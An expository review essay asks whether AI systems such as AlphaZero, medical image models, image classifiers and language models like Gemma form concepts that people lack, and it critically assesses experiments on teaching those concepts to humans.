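Schut and colleagues attribute much of the difference between AlphaZero and the grandmasters to how each connects concepts with positions. Human players learn which ideas usually matter in a given kind of position, and this narrows what they look for. AlphaZero puts less weight on the value of the pieces and switches more readily between the two sides of the board. On this account, the players already had most of the relevant concepts and learned to consider them in positions where they would normally have dismissed them. The bishop example fits this well, since strong players already know about provoking weaknesses and sacrificing queens, though knowing when to combine the two is still useful.

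The Lichess post suggests that grandmasters often already know a concept and see that it applies, but reject the right move because they miss something several moves deep. In the queen sacrifice, White is better with the pawn on h6 and much worse with it on h7, and a player may need to calculate both lines to the end to find that out. If so, AlphaZero found 9.Bg5 because it calculates better. This plausibly explains why the grandmaster failed at first, but it explains less well why scores rose in the third phase, since a short lesson would hardly have improved a champion's calculation. The players might, however, have learned from the lesson which moves were worth calculating.

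Priming is the hardest explanation to dismiss. After seeing a dozen or more of AlphaZero's solutions, a player might have started looking for quiet, odd-looking moves. The first grandmaster, who solved none of the opening puzzles, had the most to gain from this and improved the most. Schut and colleagues argue that top players are less prone to priming because they already search routinely for non-obvious ideas. Their argument has some merit, but in the first phase these players missed three-quarters of the moves AlphaZero preferred.

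The scoring also rewards familiarity with AlphaZero's style. A player who found a different move of equal strength would get no credit. Schut and colleagues note that AlphaZero aims for the best move, while people also play against an opponent who may be short of time or energy. A grandmaster might reasonably avoid a plan that is sound but difficult for a human to carry out. AlphaZero is so much stronger than any person that a move it agrees with is usually good, but some of the improvement could come from players choosing the move they now expected from AlphaZero. Scoring each move by how much it reduced the player's chances would have partly solved this problem.

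The PNAS version describes no human control group. More world champions would be hard to recruit, but the same four players could have served as their own controls. Each studied different concepts, so the final test could have included puzzles from a concept that only another player had studied. If a player improved only on their own concepts, priming would be an unlikely explanation. If they improved equally on both kinds of puzzle, they had probably learned something general about AlphaZero's play. A few decoy puzzles, in which the natural move is best, would also have shown whether players had merely become suspicious of natural moves.

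The students in the earlier teaching test had improved on random positions too, so a general effect in the grandmasters would be no surprise.

The players' comments fit several of these accounts. They called some moves "something new" and one solution a "very nice idea which is hard to spot". A player could say either about a concept they had never met or about a familiar one in an unfamiliar setting. The grandmasters probably learned something from AlphaZero's examples, and it was probably at least partly a new sense of when familiar ideas apply. The trial does not establish that they acquired the concepts that the vectors are supposed to represent.

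### Go and chess players who study with machines

Players had been learning from superhuman programs for years before anyone extracted a concept vector. The evidence is strongest in Go, where the records cover far more than four people. In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) analysed more than 5.8 million moves by professional players between 1950 and 2021, using a superhuman program to help assess them. They conclude that such programs may have improved human decisions. As decisions improved, players also made more moves that no one had previously recorded. According to *AI makes humans better*, a forum post relaying a press report on the study, 62 per cent of games contained innovative strategies in 2016 and 88 per cent in 2018.

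*Computers and chess masters* summarises work by Choi and colleagues, who found that the quality of Go moves stayed fairly stable until early 2017, when a free program based on deep learning appeared. It then rose by more than half a percentage point within a year, and levelled off at a gain of two points in less than two years. Younger players improved considerably more than older ones. A before-and-after comparison cannot establish what caused the improvement, but AlphaGo had beaten Lee Sedol in 2016, before the improvement began. The gains therefore seem to have depended more on players being able to consult a program about their own games than on seeing a few of AlphaGo's.

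The same article describes a natural experiment with Go players in the Korean army, who had no access to such a program. They did not improve significantly, while comparable players with access did. The soldiers served as something like the control group that the grandmaster trial lacked. But military service presumably changed more in a player's life than access to software, and the soldiers may have improved by an amount too small to detect in a small group.

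Go players also choose the machine's move more often than they used to. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* compares 300 years of human games with the choices of a program similar to AlphaGo Zero, AlphaGo's self-taught successor. Agreement rose steeply from 2017, when a program of this kind became public. Like the grandmasters' scores, agreement can increase because people understand why the machine's moves are good or because they have memorised them. Memorising is especially easy in the opening, where the same positions keep coming up.

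The grandmasters learned at most part of what the programs can do. According to *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, no human Go player has exceeded an Elo rating of 3,900, while AlphaGo Zero reached 5,185. The remaining gap could be due to calculation, concepts that people have not yet acquired, or both.

There is less evidence from chess. Marginal Revolution's *AlphaZero Ideas* (2022) reprints an abstract in which Julio González-Díaz and Ignacio Palacios-Huerta treat AlphaZero's arrival as an outside shock to the chess world and claim the first causal evidence that a self-taught AI affects how people produce ideas. Schut and colleagues are more cautious, citing the paper as raising preliminary questions about whether players have adopted AlphaZero's ideas.

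AlphaZero often pushed its h-pawn, the one at the edge of the board, towards the opposing king. The magazine *New in Chess*, reporting on the tournaments of 2019, describes Magnus Carlsen, then world champion, using this plan successfully and acknowledging AlphaZero as an inspiration. A book about AlphaZero's games, *Game Changer*, had already devoted a chapter to it. People found the plan by reading the games and could describe it in a sentence. Schut and colleagues consider this way of learning limited, because people studying the games mostly notice patterns that resemble ideas they already have.

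### A larger experiment with a simpler task

Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2026), in *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture*, ran a much larger experiment with proper controls, though not in chess. They recruited 1,155 people online and registered their predictions in advance. Each participant moved through a series of networks of linked points, making ten moves in each network to collect as many rewards as possible. A move could cost 50 points or earn up to 400. Someone who always took the best immediate reward could earn at most 2,000 points. The largest rewards became available only after at least three losses, and a player who accepted exactly three could reach 2,650:

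3 × (−50) + 7 × 400 = 2,650

The researchers set up 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. In half of the populations, three players in the first generation were machines that had trained on 1,000 networks. The other half had only human players. Everyone in a later generation could choose a player from the previous one, watch that player's moves, copy them and then try the same network alone. They finished by solving new networks, so they could not succeed by remembering a particular route.

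Only one of the 600 people in the human-only populations discovered the strategy of accepting early losses, and four others learned it as a result. People picked it up in all 15 populations that started with machines, and in nine of those, at least one person in every later generation used it. No one in the final generation had watched a machine directly, yet these populations still earned significantly more than the human-only ones.

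The participants also wrote down how they approached the task. In the populations that had started with machines, about 30 to 50 per cent of people in each later generation described accepting losses on purpose. Almost nobody did in the human-only populations, except in the one population that had found the strategy. Those who described it had evidently understood the principle rather than just imitating a sequence of moves.

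This is good evidence that a machine can find a strategy that people usually miss, and that people can learn it, use it on new problems and teach it to others, but it is not evidence about a concept people have no words for. Everyone knows that a short-term loss can lead to a larger gain, and the participants could say so. Most of them were not inclined to accept such a loss here, much as the grandmasters may not have been inclined to consider a queen sacrifice.

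Brinkmann and colleagues also had to adjust the task to get this result. In pilot experiments, people discovered the simpler strategies without help from machines. Other strategies required long and precise sequences of actions, and participants could not learn them well enough to pass them on. They may have struggled with the length and precision even where the underlying idea was familiar. They also had little time to practise, as the median session in the main experiment lasted under 14 minutes.

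## Do image and science models use features that experts cannot name?

Some medical image models pick up information that specialists do not see in the same pictures, such as a patient's sex. These models are easier to judge than AlphaZero in one respect, because the patient's record shows whether the model was right, whereas a grandmaster's answer to a puzzle counted as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's move. Sex is an ordinary concept, so if anything here lacks a name, it is whatever the model responds to in the picture.

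### Sex from a photograph of the retina

Eye doctors look for disease in photographs of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. These photographs show blood vessels, the optic disc (where the optic nerve leaves the eye) and the fovea, a small pit that provides the sharpest vision. In *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning* (2017), Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues trained networks on photographs from 284,335 patients to predict facts that doctors do not normally read from the retina.

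The network predicted sex with an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.97, which means that if you picked a man and a woman at random, it would give the man the higher "male" score 97% of the time. An AUC of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The network's other predictions were weaker. Its estimates of age were off by 3.26 years on average, compared with 7.06 for always guessing the mean, and its estimates of body mass index were barely better than the mean.

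The AUC for sex was the same in two groups of new patients, one from a British research project and one from an American screening service for diabetic eye disease, but the training photographs came from the same two sources. *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* reports a test on photographs from a new source. Its network, trained on 84,743 photographs from the British project, identified sex correctly in 86.5 per cent of cases from that project and 78.6 per cent at an eye hospital that had supplied no training data. At the hospital, accuracy was 85.4 per cent for healthy eyes and 69.4 per cent for eyes with disease of the fovea. Since accuracy hardly fell for healthy eyes, the network was probably responding to the eye and not to some quirk of the original cameras, though the hospital test used only 252 photographs.

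The drop for diseased foveas suggests that the fovea matters, but Poplin and colleagues found signs of a different location. They made attention maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that contribute most to a prediction, and asked ophthalmologists to judge them without knowing what each network was predicting. The maps for sex mainly highlighted the optic disc. Both locations could matter, because networks trained on different photographs may use different cues. The maps also came from smaller networks than the ones that achieved the reported accuracy, and the larger networks may have relied on something else.

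Even a correct map of the image regions a model relies on shows only where the relevant feature is. If the map highlights the optic disc, the model could be using the disc's size, its colour or the sharpness of its edge.

### Turning a network's cues into measurements

Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, tried to identify the cues and then teach them to people. They collected 4,746 photographs, leaving out diseased eyes so that a network could not exploit illnesses more common in one sex, and trained their own network on 3,306 of them. It reached an AUC of 0.66 on test photographs from one source and 0.73 on those from another. A second network, trained the same way on shuffled labels, did no better than chance.

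The researchers then examined attention maps and used a program to alter photographs to maximize the network's "male" or "female" score. Making a photograph more "male" added thick, tube-like structures that resembled blood vessels and gave the optic disc a sharper edge. From these impressions they wrote 14 measurable hypotheses, such as that male eyes have more vessel branches.

They tested all 14 on 100 photographs that the network had never seen. Nine showed a significant difference between the sexes, so they tested those nine on 400 more photographs, and five showed the difference again. The averages below are from the second test, and the gaps are in standard deviations.

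| Measurement | Male eyes | Female eyes | Gap in first test | Gap in second test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nodes in the vessel network | 349 | 333 | 0.98 | 0.30 |
| Vessel branches | 351 | 335 | 1.07 | 0.27 |
| Total length of branches | 11,381 | 11,148 | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| Vessel coverage, upper quarter nearest the temple | 14.2% | 13.9% | 0.61 | 0.19 |
| Brightness around the optic disc | 0.669 | 0.682 | 0.35 | 0.24 |

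The gaps shrank in the second test, as one would expect when researchers pick out differences from a small first sample, where chance can make them look larger than they are. Without the second test, the researchers would have reported nine differences, several of which looked large.

The evidence for the five results is also weaker than it looks. The published p-values match one-sided tests, which count only differences in the predicted direction. This is defensible because the hypotheses specified a direction, but two-sided tests with the same correction for multiple comparisons would leave only three significant results: the nodes, the branches and the brightness. The first two are nearly the same measurement. The 500 photographs in the two tests also seem to come from only 367 patients, and two eyes from one person are not independent evidence. On this evidence, male eyes probably have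 a slightly richer network of vessels and a slightly darker area around the optic disc.

These tests compare male and female eyes, so they do not show how much the network relies on each difference. To find that out, the researchers would have had to change only the vessels in a photograph, or only the brightness around the disc, and measure how the network's answer changed.

### Teaching the cues to people

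Delavari and colleagues then recruited 26 ophthalmologists and 31 people with no experience of retinal photographs. Each participant saw 100 pairs of photographs, each pair showing one male and one female eye, and had to choose the male one. The ophthalmologists were right 51.6 per cent of the time and the others 52.0 per cent. Neither result was significantly better than guessing.

Participants then had a lesson of about 15 minutes, which described the differences, showed examples, and gave them 50 practice pairs with the correct answers. In a second block of 100 pairs without feedback, the ophthalmologists scored 65.9 per cent and the others 66.2 per cent. Experience with retinas made no difference before or after the lesson. Delavari and colleagues compare this with research on telling the sex of day-old chicks, in which novices quickly matched professionals once someone pointed out a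 simple distinguishing feature. In both cases people learned to apply the cue quickly, so the difficulty seems to have been finding it.

When people choose between one male and one female eye, their share of correct answers measures the same thing as an AUC, so the participants' 66 per cent is directly comparable with the network's AUCs of 0.66 and 0.73. Delavari and colleagues consider the participants' score consistent with people having learned everything the team had extracted from the network.

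This is doubtful because the five differences are small. If the measurements have roughly bell-shaped distributions, a person who used only a perfect count of vessel nodes would choose correctly in about 58 per cent of pairs. Someone who measured all five features perfectly would reach about 65 per cent if the features were independent, and probably less in practice, since the vessel measurements overlap. Yet people judging by eye scored 66 per cent. Either the test pairs differed more than the 400 photographs did, or participants learned something else from the 50 practice pairs. A group that practised with the answers but never heard the descriptions would have helped to distinguish these explanations. If that group had done equally well, people would have learned a cue that nobody had described.

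The study still improves on the grandmaster trial. It had 57 participants instead of four, and they demonstrably could not do the task beforehand. The correct answers did not depend on a machine's choices, so participants could not have gained by adapting to its style. The proposed cues are explicit enough for another laboratory to measure, whereas the grandmasters received only examples.

But experts could already name all of these cues. Ophthalmologists knew what vessel branches are, for example, but did not know that the number differs slightly between the sexes. The method could hardly have found an unnamed concept, because a cue became a hypothesis only if a researcher noticed it and could describe it as a measurement.

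Poplin and colleagues trained their network on about 540 times as many photographs as this one, and it reached 0.97. Unnamed cues could account for some of the gap, but their network may also have measured familiar properties more precisely. Delavari and colleagues cite a study by Yamashita and others that combined standard measurements of the retina and identified sex with 77.9 per cent accuracy. They note that it tested about 40 measurements without correcting for the number of tests, so some of the differences may be spurious. Even so, familiar measurements may explain much of what the networks do.

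### Race from X-rays

Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race. They define race as a social, political and legal category, distinct from genetic ancestry. The networks reached AUCs of 0.91 to 0.99 on X-rays, 0.87 to 0.96 on chest CT scans and 0.81 on mammograms, and did well on images from hospitals outside the training data. Another group had reported an AUC of only 0.66 on 1,296 chest X-rays, which Gichoya and colleagues suggest may be due to that group's training method.

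Radiologists widely believe that they cannot tell a patient's race from an X-ray. Gichoya and colleagues describe this belief as tacit, so it is weaker evidence than the ophthalmologists' failure with retinas, which was measured.

The researchers checked whether the networks relied on a familiar trait that differs between groups. Body mass index alone gave an AUC of 0.55, and disease labels gave at most 0.61. Breast density and age together also gave 0.61, compared with 0.81 for the mammogram network. A model that combined age, sex, disease and body build reached 0.65, while networks given the chest X-rays scored more than 0.95. The networks did about as well on patients whose X-rays showed no disease.

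Average bone density differs between Black and white patients, and bone appears bright on an X-ray. *Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021), the preprint of the same study, describes removing bone-density information by capping the brightness of every pixel at 60 per cent. A network trained on the altered chest X-rays still identified Black patients with an AUC of 0.96 in one dataset and 0.94 in another.

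No single part of the picture proved essential either. The preprint reports that when the researchers divided chest X-rays into nine squares and blanked out any one of them, the AUC for identifying white patients stayed at 0.90 or 0.91. With only one square visible, it ranged from 0.60 to 0.88, depending on the square. When the researchers filtered out the broad shapes and left only fine detail, the radiologists could no longer tell that some of the pictures were X-rays, but networks still identified race well. A network did better than chance even on images shrunk to four pixels by four.

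In most of these experiments, the researchers trained a new network on the altered images, so the results show that many parts of an X-ray contain information about race, but not which parts the original network used. If bone is removed from the images, a new network may learn another cue. The preprint also describes adding noise or blur only to the test images, which reveals more about the cues a trained network uses. Noise lowered the AUC to between 0.74 and 0.80, and blur lowered it to between 0.64 and 0.72. The network evidently relied heavily on detail that these changes obscured.

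### What the X-ray models may have been using

Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023), in *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*, found that a model could identify race from only the number of pixels at each brightness level. The counts contain no information about position, so they show no anatomy, such as lungs or ribs, for a radiologist to recognise.

This helps to explain why no region was essential, since every square of an X-ray has its own mixture of greys. It is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because networks also succeeded on images that kept only fine detail after filtering had removed the broad areas of light and dark. Gichoya and colleagues also found that average brightness thresholds for different tissues carried no usable information about race, so the cue cannot simply be that one group's X-rays are lighter.

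The mixture of greys in a chest x-ray depends on the patient's body and on how the hospital takes and processes the picture. *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (2024) reports that these technical choices, including the patient's position in front of the machine, affect how well AI recognises race.

Gichoya and colleagues had considered whether networks could detect race from differences in how X-rays were taken. In two of their datasets, all patients had their X-rays taken in the same places by the same processes, and networks trained on images from a single hospital or a single type of equipment could still identify race. But staff can use the same machine differently, for example by X-raying patients lying down if they are too ill to stand. If illness or access to care differs between racial groups, position will be a clue to race even within one hospital.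 Other hospitals may have the same pattern, so a network that also works there could still be relying on position.

It is unclear how much of the networks' accuracy comes from such choices. The part that does reflects how hospitals treat patients rather than a hidden anatomical difference. A cue of this kind is easy to name once someone has thought of it, and people already have the concept of "lying down".

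A diagnostic model might pick up the same information without being trained to. The preprint describes a test of this on a network trained to detect disease. With the network's internal settings fixed and only a new final layer trained to predict race, it reached an AUC of 0.86 for Black patients. Like a probe for hooked beaks, this shows that the network's activations contain the information, but not that its diagnoses depend on it. *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* gives more reason for concern, because it reports that reducing the influence of the technical factors also reduced bias in underdiagnosis, the failure to flag patients who are ill.

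### Images that look mislabelled

Adversarial examples first made researchers suspect that networks use patterns people cannot see. An adversarial example is an image altered so slightly that people notice no change, although a network changes its answer. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue that the network is often responding to real patterns in the image. They propose that ordinary photographs contain faint patterns that predict the correct label, and that the alteration replaces one class's patterns with another's.

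They call these patterns non-robust features. A feature here is any numerical property of an image, not an entry in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary. Take a task with two classes, and let y be +1 for cats and −1 for dogs. A feature f is useful if it tends to be positive for cats and negative for dogs, so that

average of y · f(x) > 0

over the images x. Now suppose that an opponent may change each image by a small amount δ, chosen to do as much damage as possible. The feature is robust if it remains useful, so that

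average of the smallest possible y · f(x + δ) > 0

A feature is non-robust if it meets the first condition but fails the second. The outline of an ear should survive a change too small to see, but a faint texture spread over thousands of pixels may not, because many tiny changes can add up to reverse it.

To test whether such features help with ordinary images, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set whose labels look wrong to people. For example, they slightly altered a photograph of a dog until an existing network classified it as a cat. The picture still looked like a dog, but they labeled it "cat". They altered and relabeled the whole collection this way, trained a new network from scratch on it, and then tested that network on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

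A person who learned from this collection would conclude that "cat" means an animal that looks like a dog, or that the labels were random. The new network still learned to classify ordinary photographs correctly at a useful rate. It had never seen a normal cat labeled "cat", so it must have learned from whatever the alterations added, and ordinary pictures of cats must contain the same thing.

*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes the experiment's two versions by the features a network could learn from. In one, the researchers chose the new label at random, so only the non-robust features predicted it, not the animal's visible shape. In the other, the new label depended on the original class. If every dog was relabelled "cat", a network could also learn that dog shapes mean "cat", which would mislead it on ordinary photographs. Success in the second version is therefore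 more striking, because the faint patterns had to outweigh a misleading visible cue.

Ilyas and colleagues also built the opposite collection, in which only robust features were useful. Networks trained on it in the normal way were considerably harder to fool, which supports the view that the weakness comes at least partly from the data and not only from how networks learn.

### Are such features knowledge?

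The relabelling experiment may not show that networks use unfamiliar features, because the new network could have learned faint versions of familiar ones. An alteration that pushes a picture towards "cat" might, for example, add an ear too dim for people to notice. One way to check would be to amplify the alterations until people can see them.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) raises a different objection. It argues that if non-robust features were as useful as natural ones, a network should be able to learn good general-purpose representations from them alone, and it concludes that they are not real features. By this standard, a real feature should remain useful when a network is trained in another way, beyond predicting the labels in one dataset. Schut and colleagues' definition of a concept includes a similar requirement, that it be reusable, although AlphaZero's concepts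 had to be useful only to another version of AlphaZero.

*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* argues that some adversarial examples, which it calls adversarial bugs, do not use features of the data and instead result from blind spots in a particular network's weights. A successful attack therefore does not by itself show that the network has found a pattern people missed. The relabelling experiment is stronger evidence, because a second network learned the pattern and used it on unaltered photographs. It shows that a dataset can contain useful patterns that people cannot see, but not that every attack exploits one.

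Whether a useful pattern is also an accident depends on where people want to use the model, as with the cuckoos and the forest paths. Ordinary test photographs usually come from the same collection as the training photographs, so a trace left by a camera or an image format could pass the relabelling test. Photographs from other sources would be a better test if they do not share the suspected accident. The X-ray studies show that this is hard to arrange, because unrelated hospitals may still position patients in similar ways. Of these cases, the retinal cues have the strongest evidence of being knowledge about the world, because researchers measured some of them directly in new eyes.

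Brittleness does not by itself make a feature incomprehensible, although Ilyas and colleagues describe non-robust features as "brittle and (thus) incomprehensible to humans". People may miss a pattern because their eyes are not sensitive enough, but understand it once an instrument makes it visible. Bats, for example, call at pitches too high for people to hear, but naturalists learn to identify species using a detector that lowers the pitch. To show that people cannot learn a non-robust feature, researchers would have to amplify it, teach people with the amplified images, and find that those people still could not sort new ones.

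## Do language models have concepts that human words miss?

In a 2025 position paper, Hewitt and colleagues argue against the view that language models use mostly human concepts and can describe any others, and they propose new words for people and machines to share. One might expect that view to be right because language models learn from text that people wrote and answer in words, whereas AlphaZero developed its chess concepts without seeing a human game. Later experiments found that models can attach unexpected meanings to ordinary words, and that a model can report only a small part of what it represents. Neither result establishes that a language model has a concept people lack.

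### The case for new words

Hewitt and colleagues treat interpretability as a communication problem. People want machines to grasp human concepts, such as safety, and want to learn the useful concepts machines have formed. Existing words can hinder both. A researcher who calls a unit "sentiment" may stop looking for ways it differs from the human notion. A new label, such as "sentiment" with a small M for "machine", would remind the researcher to keep looking.

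New words should also have a useful level of detail. A full record of a network's calculations is exact but too specific to reuse, like a word for the precise position of the chairs around one table. The statement that AlphaZero readily gives up pieces for a better position is easy to understand but too vague to help anyone control or trust the program. Words that survive in ordinary language fall between these extremes. They also combine with other words, as "house" does in "houseboat" and "courthouse".

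The paper assumes that people and machines form different concepts. Its main examples are AlphaGo's 37th move and the trial with four grandmasters. Hewitt and colleagues read the trial's results as showing that AlphaZero's concepts were "alien, but learnable", but the trial was too small and too open to other explanations to support that. Both examples also come from board games. For language models, the paper notes that changing one meaningless word in a prompt can drastically alter the response, for reasons people don't yet understand. A blind spot in the network could cause this as easily as an unfamiliar concept could.

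A sceptic can accept that models have quirks but doubt that describing them requires new words. Training on human text rewards a model for using human categories, because those categories help predict what people write. Where English has no word for something, a phrase is usually enough. Hewitt and colleagues concede that a long description may be enough for any concept. If it always is, people can understand AI with their existing vocabulary, only more slowly, and new words are useful only for convenience.

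The sceptic's first point is weaker, because predicting human text also requires a model to track things that writers seldom think about, such as how many characters are already on the current line. Training on text therefore makes human concepts likely but does not rule out others. Whether more capable models converge on human concepts is a wider question.

It is easier to test whether a phrase can always replace a word. In the position paper, Hewitt and colleagues asked Gemma, a small language model from Google, to keep its answers to 400 to 600 words or 600 to 1,000 words, but it never did so on their test questions. When they trained a new word to replace "ensure" in the request, many more answers fell within the range. They also asked Gemma to guess a randomly chosen number from 1 to 9. It nearly always guessed 5 or 7, so it had only about a 20 per cent chance of finding the number in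 100 attempts, compared with 69 per cent for ten random guesses. A new word trained to mean "different from your previous answers" made its guesses much more varied. In both cases the concept was an ordinary human one, and the new word made the model act on it more reliably.

### Adding a word to a frozen model

Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, developed this method further and used it to ask a model what its new words meant. A language model first converts each word, or piece of a word, into a list of numbers called an embedding. The researchers added one new word to the vocabulary of Gemma-3-4B-IT, a later version of Gemma, and started it with the embedding of an unrelated existing word. They froze the rest of the model.

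To give the word a meaning, they had a stronger model answer 700 varied questions three times each in a particular manner, such as in a single sentence. They added "Give me a ___ answer" to each question, with the new word in the gap, and trained only the word's embedding until the word made Gemma answer in that manner. Gemma behaves as it did before when the word isn't in the prompt.

Each training example pairs a response in the desired manner, the chosen one, with one of Gemma's ordinary responses, the rejected one. Let gain(y) be the amount by which training has raised the log-probability of a response y. In the form given by Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025), in *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, training minimises

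−log σ(β · [gain(chosen) − gain(rejected)]) − log σ(β · gain(chosen))

Here σ converts any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β is a constant that sets how strongly differences count. The first term rewards the model for favouring the chosen response over the rejected one. On its own, it would allow both to become less probable as long as the rejected one's probability fell further, so the second term rewards the model for making the chosen response more probable.

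The researchers then asked Gemma what the word meant. They requested synonyms, and they also put twelve open questions to it, such as what kinds of responses the word describes. A stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, condensed the replies to the twelve questions into one long description. A model can easily invent a plausible definition, so the last step was to take the new word out of the prompt, put the synonym or description in its place, and see whether Gemma still behaved the same way. Hewitt and colleagues call this plug-in evaluation. They report the result as the share of the gap closed between Gemma's ordinary behaviour and the training examples:

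gap closed = (score with the word or description − ordinary score) / (score of the training examples − ordinary score)

A value above 100 per cent means that Gemma went further than the examples did.

| Trained behaviour | New word | Long description | First synonym | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | −1% | 24% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 36% | 58% |
| Single-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% | 86% |
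| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 2% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 17% | 33% |
| Refusal | 95% | 76% | 23% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 13% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 25% | 39% |

The long descriptions did nearly as well as the trained words, although Gemma had never been given a definition of any of those words. When asked about the word for wrong answers, it wrote that such responses show "a complete lack of understanding of the prompt". Gemma could evidently describe in English some of what the word does.

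The 83 per cent average probably overstates that knowledge, because Gemini wrote the descriptions from Gemma's replies to the questionnaire, which could display the trained behaviour as well as describe it. Gemini also saw replies that Gemma had given without the new word. If one set was much shorter than the other, Gemini could have written "answer briefly" even if Gemma had said nothing useful. Hewitt and colleagues suspect something similar happened with "like", where Gemini may have noticed how often the word appeared.

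A description can also produce the right effect without capturing the meaning. The description for wrong answers told Gemma, among other things, to reply with a random word or a string of characters, and it closed 127 per cent of the gap. Gibberish is a wrong answer, but a person who asked for one would usually expect a sentence.

### Machine-only synonyms

The single-word synonyms did much worse, with the first one Gemma gave for each word averaging 25 per cent. That average is raised by "statement", which Gemma gave for the word for single-sentence answers. The other six average 15 per cent. In an earlier, informal experiment, the researchers had trained a word for single-sentence answers and asked Gemma for ten synonyms. They were surprised that the list included "lack".

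Asking Gemma for "a lack answer" cut the average length of its responses from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The training examples averaged 1.2 sentences, so "lack" closed about 65 per cent of the gap between Gemma's usual length and theirs. Asked for a lack answer on how to make tiramisu, Gemma gave a recipe that consisted mostly of "Mascarpone. Coffee. Ladyfingers. Repeat." The word also worked on Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had not been trained on it, and cut that model's median response from 37 sentences to 4.

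Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms, because they reliably change a model's behaviour in a way that people would not expect. They note that "lack" shares no word fragments with any synonym for brevity they know of, such as "laconic", which rules out shared fragments as the explanation. "Lack" also affects Gemini, so the effect is not a quirk of one network, though Google makes both models and they may have learned from similar text. "Record", another of Gemma's suggestions for the single-sentence word, closed none of the gap, which shows that not just any odd word shortens the answers.

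The researchers relied on their own sense of English to claim that people do not share the synonym. Someone asked for "a lack answer" might well guess that it meant a skimpy one. If people asked to write "lack" answers also wrote short ones, the synonym would not be unique to machines.

Some of the other synonyms may come from the embedding each word started with. The word for frequent use of "like" started with the embedding of "single", and Gemma's synonyms for it included "solitary", "lone", "isolated" and "single" itself. None of these closed more than 5 per cent of the gap. The word for short answers started as "accurate", and its synonyms included "exact", "precise" and "accurate". These did shorten the answers, with "accurate" alone closing 27 per cent of the gap, so the starting word was not as neutral as intended. Training the same behaviour from several starting words would show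 which synonyms come from the behaviour.

Brevity is a human concept. So are flattery, refusal and the other trained behaviours, since the researchers had to describe each one to produce the training examples. "Lack" is therefore a word used in an unfamiliar way for a familiar concept. Park and colleagues describe a more extreme case, from research by Cloud and others. A model told to love owls generated lists of numbers, and a second model trained on those numbers came to love owls too. People cannot read the message in the numbers, but they understand the idea of loving owls.

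Park and colleagues also repeated the neologism experiment on a different model, Mistral 7B, with one new word for answers under 50 words and another for answers suited to young schoolchildren. The model gave ordinary synonyms, such as "brief" and "succinct" for the first and "childlike" and "simple" for the second. The trained word for short answers cut the average length from 303 words to 53, and a plain English instruction cut it to 55. For the child-friendly answers, the plain instruction closed about 86 per cent of the gap and the trained word 69 per cent. In these tests, unlike those of exact length, a plain instruction worked about as well as the trained word or better.

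Mistral also coined words of its own. When asked to describe child-friendly answers, it produced "mutexpoitary" and "poornessily", and explained the second as making things simple and easy for everyone to understand. Park and colleagues suspect that these were failed attempts at the new word, because Mistral had seen that word in questions but never in answers. Hewitt and colleagues had prevented Gemma from producing its new words. Even if "poornessily" has a consistent meaning for Mistral, the model's explanation suggests that humans already have words for that meaning.

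### Concepts that depend on a model's own judgement

Neologism learning starts from examples of a behaviour, so it cannot discover a concept unless the examples contain it. In two experiments, a model chose the examples, so they could have contained concepts that nobody had specified.

The first, in the position paper, was a word for what Gemma considers a good answer. Hewitt and colleagues had Gemma answer each question several times and score its own answers. They then trained the word on the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. When they used the word to ask for "extremely good" answers, Gemma scored its responses 3.8 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.2 when they asked for "extremely not good" ones. The gap is small partly because Gemma gives most answers a 4. When the researchers asked for a tiramisu recipe, the "good" version was effusive, and the "not good" version was a refusal on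 safety grounds. The researchers learned something about Gemma's standards that they had not specified, but they could describe it with ordinary words like "effusive" and "refusal".

The second experiment, in the neologism study, comes closer to a machine concept. Hewitt and colleagues trained a word, labeled "likely", for responses to which a stronger Gemini model assigns higher probability. An answer qualifies if its average log-probability per byte under Gemini is at least 0.03 higher than that of a reference answer. This definition is easy to understand, but a person probably couldn't tell which of two answers meets it just by reading them. If Gemma can learn to produce such answers, it must pick up on some property of the text that correlates with Gemini's probabilities.

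They trained a new word for "likely" together with one for short answers and another for answers containing more numbers. When they used the new word to ask for a likely answer, Gemma succeeded 67 per cent of the time, compared with 28 per cent when they put five examples in the prompt instead. The new word conveyed something that the examples alone did not.

The new word for "likely" may have largely meant "short" to Gemma. Asked only for a short answer, Gemma produced one that qualified as likely 72 per cent of the time, more often than when it was asked for a likely answer. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that training on answers that were both short and likely helped Gemma to learn "likely". But when asked for an answer that was both likely and numerical, Gemma gave short answers only 4 per cent of the time, yet 24 per cent of its answers still qualified as likely, compared with 11 per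 cent when it had examples instead of the new words. So "likely" had some meaning beyond "short", but it was much less effective when the model could not rely on brevity.

Nobody knows what that remaining meaning is. It could be a combination of familiar properties, such as common words and predictable phrasing, or something people have never picked out. The self-description results cover the seven simpler behaviours but not this one. A useful next step would be to have Gemma describe "likely" and test whether people could use the description to sort new answers. Success would show that people can learn the concept. If they could not sort the answers, the description might be poor or the concept might be difficult, and researchers would need to try other ways of teaching it to tell which.

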